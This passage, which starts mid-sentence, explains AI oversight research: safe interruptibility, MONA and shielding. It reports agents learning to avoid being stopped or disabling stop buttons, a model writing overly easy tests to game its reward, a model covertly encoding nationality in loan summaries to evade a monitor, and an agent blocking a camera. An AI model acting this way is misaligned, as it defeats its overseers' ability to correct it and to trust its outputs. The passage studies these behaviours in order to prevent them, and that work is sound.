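where t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, for a total of about four hours. But ρ rose to around 100,000 once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden area. If the agent had already been that careful at the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the agent may need 100 million frames to find all the ledges it could fall from, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year. They suggest training agents to seek out catastrophes in a simulator, or calling the person only when the agent nears an unfamiliar or dangerous area.

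According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), robot training still generally depends on a person to watch the robot, decide when to step in, and correct it. The paper's method gives these jobs to a second agent that learns alongside the robot, and keeps the person as a backup.

### Being stopped

*UniIntervene++* also describes RLIF, an earlier method that gives the robot a negative reward whenever a person takes over. The robot therefore learns to avoid situations in which people take over. This is useful if they take over because the robot is about to make a mistake, but not if they do so for an unrelated reason.

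Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, a person shuts it down and carries it inside. These interruptions lower the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted it to prefer outdoor work. Orseau and Armstrong look for learning rules that such interruptions don't affect.

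A three-state example shows why the learning rule matters. A robot starts at a gate. It can go to a hall, where it earns 6 points, or to a yard, where it can load a crate for 10 points or stand still for 0. The rollout then ends. On half of the robot's visits to the yard, a person forces it to stand still.

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate towards

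r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor (here 1) and the maximum is over all the actions a′ available there. Sarsa moves its estimate towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action the robot actually takes next.

Under both rules, the robot learns that loading is worth 10 and standing still is worth 0. When Q-learning estimates the value of going to the yard, it uses the best action there, so the value is 10 however often the person intervenes. Sarsa averages over what the robot does, which is loading half the time and standing still the other half.

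| Learning rule | Value of the hall | Value of the yard | The robot prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 6 | 10 | the yard |
| Sarsa | 6 | 5 | the hall |
| Sarsa, modified | 6 | 10 | the yard |

Orseau and Armstrong propose a modified version of Sarsa that updates its estimate with an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the action the person imposed. Under unmodified Sarsa, the robot avoids the yard if the person stops it on more than 40% of visits.

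The Sarsa robot earns 6 points per rollout, more than the average of 5 that the Q-learning robot earns while the interruptions continue. Orseau and Armstrong accept the Q-learning robot's lower reward because they want the robot to act as if nobody would interrupt it again. A robot that learns to avoid interruptions might disable its stop button as well as avoid the yard.

Q-learning is unaffected only if the training program records standing still as the robot's own action. If the program records that the robot tried to load the crate and got nothing, Q-learning will also value loading at 5.

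Interruptions can also prevent exploration. If the person stopped the robot on every visit to the yard, it would never discover that loading earns 10 points. Orseau and Armstrong's proof therefore requires the agent to ignore some stop commands, with a probability that shrinks over time. One schedule they allow sets this probability to 1/ln t at step t, which is about 7% after a million steps. A smaller multiple of 1/ln t also works, but gives the agent fewer chances to explore where people usually stop it. A developer who needs the button to work every time would have to give up the proof's guarantee or let the agent learn about the yard some other way.

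Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which include PPO and GRPO, can easily be made safe to interrupt. In the example, a policy-gradient robot earns 5.5 points on average if it chooses the hall and the yard equally often. The yard has an advantage of −0.5, so training makes the robot avoid it, as Sarsa does. Discarding the interrupted rollouts would solve the problem here, because every remaining visit to the yard earns 10. But Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted attempts can also bias learning. If the person stops the robot mainly when it is about to drop a crate, the yard will look safer in the remaining rollouts than it is.

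### Approval instead of outcomes

Overseers who block or interrupt bad behaviour have to recognise it. A plan spread over several steps can be harder to judge, because each step may look innocent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a training method that prevents many such plans from earning reward even if nobody detects them.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early step credit for everything that follows, so step i is trained to maximise

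r(i) + γr(i+1) + γ²r(i+2) + …

MONA instead maximises

r_I(i) + r_A(i),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's forecast of how much the step will help later. The forecast must not depend on what actually happens afterwards. An agent can still learn a long plan, but only if the overseer expects each step to be useful.

In the first of three experiments, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The researchers rewarded valid and correct tests but did not check whether they were thorough. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the later reward for passing also reinforced the test-writing, and the model learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. Its programs passed them but did badly on a separate, high-quality set of tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training, but its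 programs did much better on the separate tests. The researchers ran each method ten times.

Both groups of models tried the easy-test strategy during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced it. MONA's advantage here therefore came from what it rewarded, not from keeping the model from trying bad strategies. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and they believe this subtly affected its exploration.

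In the second test, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its score dropped sharply. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

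Penalising what a monitor detects may hide behaviour without removing it, but the penalty may not have caused the hiding in this experiment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still encoded it covertly. They think the model rarely tried mentioning nationality openly because it tended not to do so even before training.

The third test was a grid world in which the agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. Farquhar and colleagues calculated policies for different planning horizons. With accurate forecasts and a one-step horizon, as in MONA, the policy pushed in one box as intended. With longer horizons, it blocked the camera. When forecasts were less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task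 at all, but even with very inaccurate forecasts, it performed well at some horizon without blocking the camera.

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming test, the model could still write a program that stores the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues think such cheating is often easier to detect than cheating that takes several steps. They advise developers to divide tasks into steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

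### Plans the overseer does not recognise

An agent trained on approval may fail to learn a good plan because the plan's first step looks useless. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go-playing program AlphaGo made in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move baffled leading players, who understood how good it was only after the game.

Suppose an overseer forecasts that a familiar opening is worth 5 points and an unusual one 2, when the unusual one is really worth 10. After enough games, ordinary reinforcement learning would favour the unusual opening. MONA would make the agent less likely to play it after each try, even if the agent won every time. More practice would not fix this, although it does fix the penalty trap, because the result of the game never affects the opening's score.

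The general argument is that stricter oversight restricts an agent to learning what its overseers already understand. This argument is stronger for approval than for blocking, because a shield allows strange moves if they are harmless, whereas an overseer must see some benefit in a move to approve it.

People can often recognise a good idea that they would not have had themselves, so MONA does not restrict an agent to what its overseers already understand. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval matches the future reward an expert would earn after each step, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. If the overseer could forecast future reward perfectly, the agent would be optimal.

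Experiments that vary the strictness of oversight give limited evidence on this argument. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in grid worlds with no shield and with shields that blocked any action whose risk of eventual harm exceeded 1% or 0.1%. This is the risk that remains if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. If a step carries an unavoidable 0.5% risk, the 1% shield allows it and the 0.1% shield blocks it. Even the looser shield can stop an agent from learning a route that needs one step with a risk above 1%. But these shields use accurate models of small worlds, so the experiment cannot show what happens when an overseer misjudges an unfamiliar plan. The camera experiment is closer to the argument because it varied the planning horizon, but it also used a small grid world. Neither experiment varied how strictly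 a person or model oversaw a language model.

One reply to the argument is to give overseers better information. A developer could commission a research team or open a prediction market to forecast how useful a step will be, so that the agent could learn any plan these forecasters recognise as promising. But forecasters may also recognise a plan that cheats. Farquhar and colleagues note that traders might spot the hidden nationality in a loan summary and correctly predict a high score without mentioning that the method was unacceptable, so the overseer would unknowingly approve the cheating.

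Another reply is simulated practice, in which the overseer takes over after the agent's step and finishes the task in a simulator. An unusual step would earn approval if it turned out to help, even if the overseer had not expected it to. But the agent could learn to influence whoever finishes the task. Farquhar and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on the loan task. A fixed copy of the model made the final decision, and they used the result as the approval. The agent learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary, and the copy's decisions depended on it. If the agent itself finishes the task in the simulator, the method becomes much like ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the agent cannot exploit anything the simulator leaves out.

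Overseers could also review plans after the fact, as Go players did with Move 37. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues to show overseers the simulated consequences of a model's answer, so that they don't reward answers merely for telling users what they want to hear. This can correct a mistaken first impression, but it makes approval depend on outcomes again, so a plan with a misleadingly good outcome can also earn approval. A more cautious version would use reviews only to teach overseers which kinds of plan work. It would score later attempts by the overseers' forecasts, though they would still need to tell a brilliant plan from a successful deception.

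Rejecting plans that an overseer cannot understand is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than the good it gives up. Suppose there are 100 such plans, of which 99 would each gain 5 points and one would lose 1,000. Rejecting them all gives up 495 points to avoid losing 1,000. If the harmful plan would lose only 100 points, accepting them all would be better. Farquhar and colleagues judged in 2025 that the possible harms were still small enough for developers to rely on better monitoring, and did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time.
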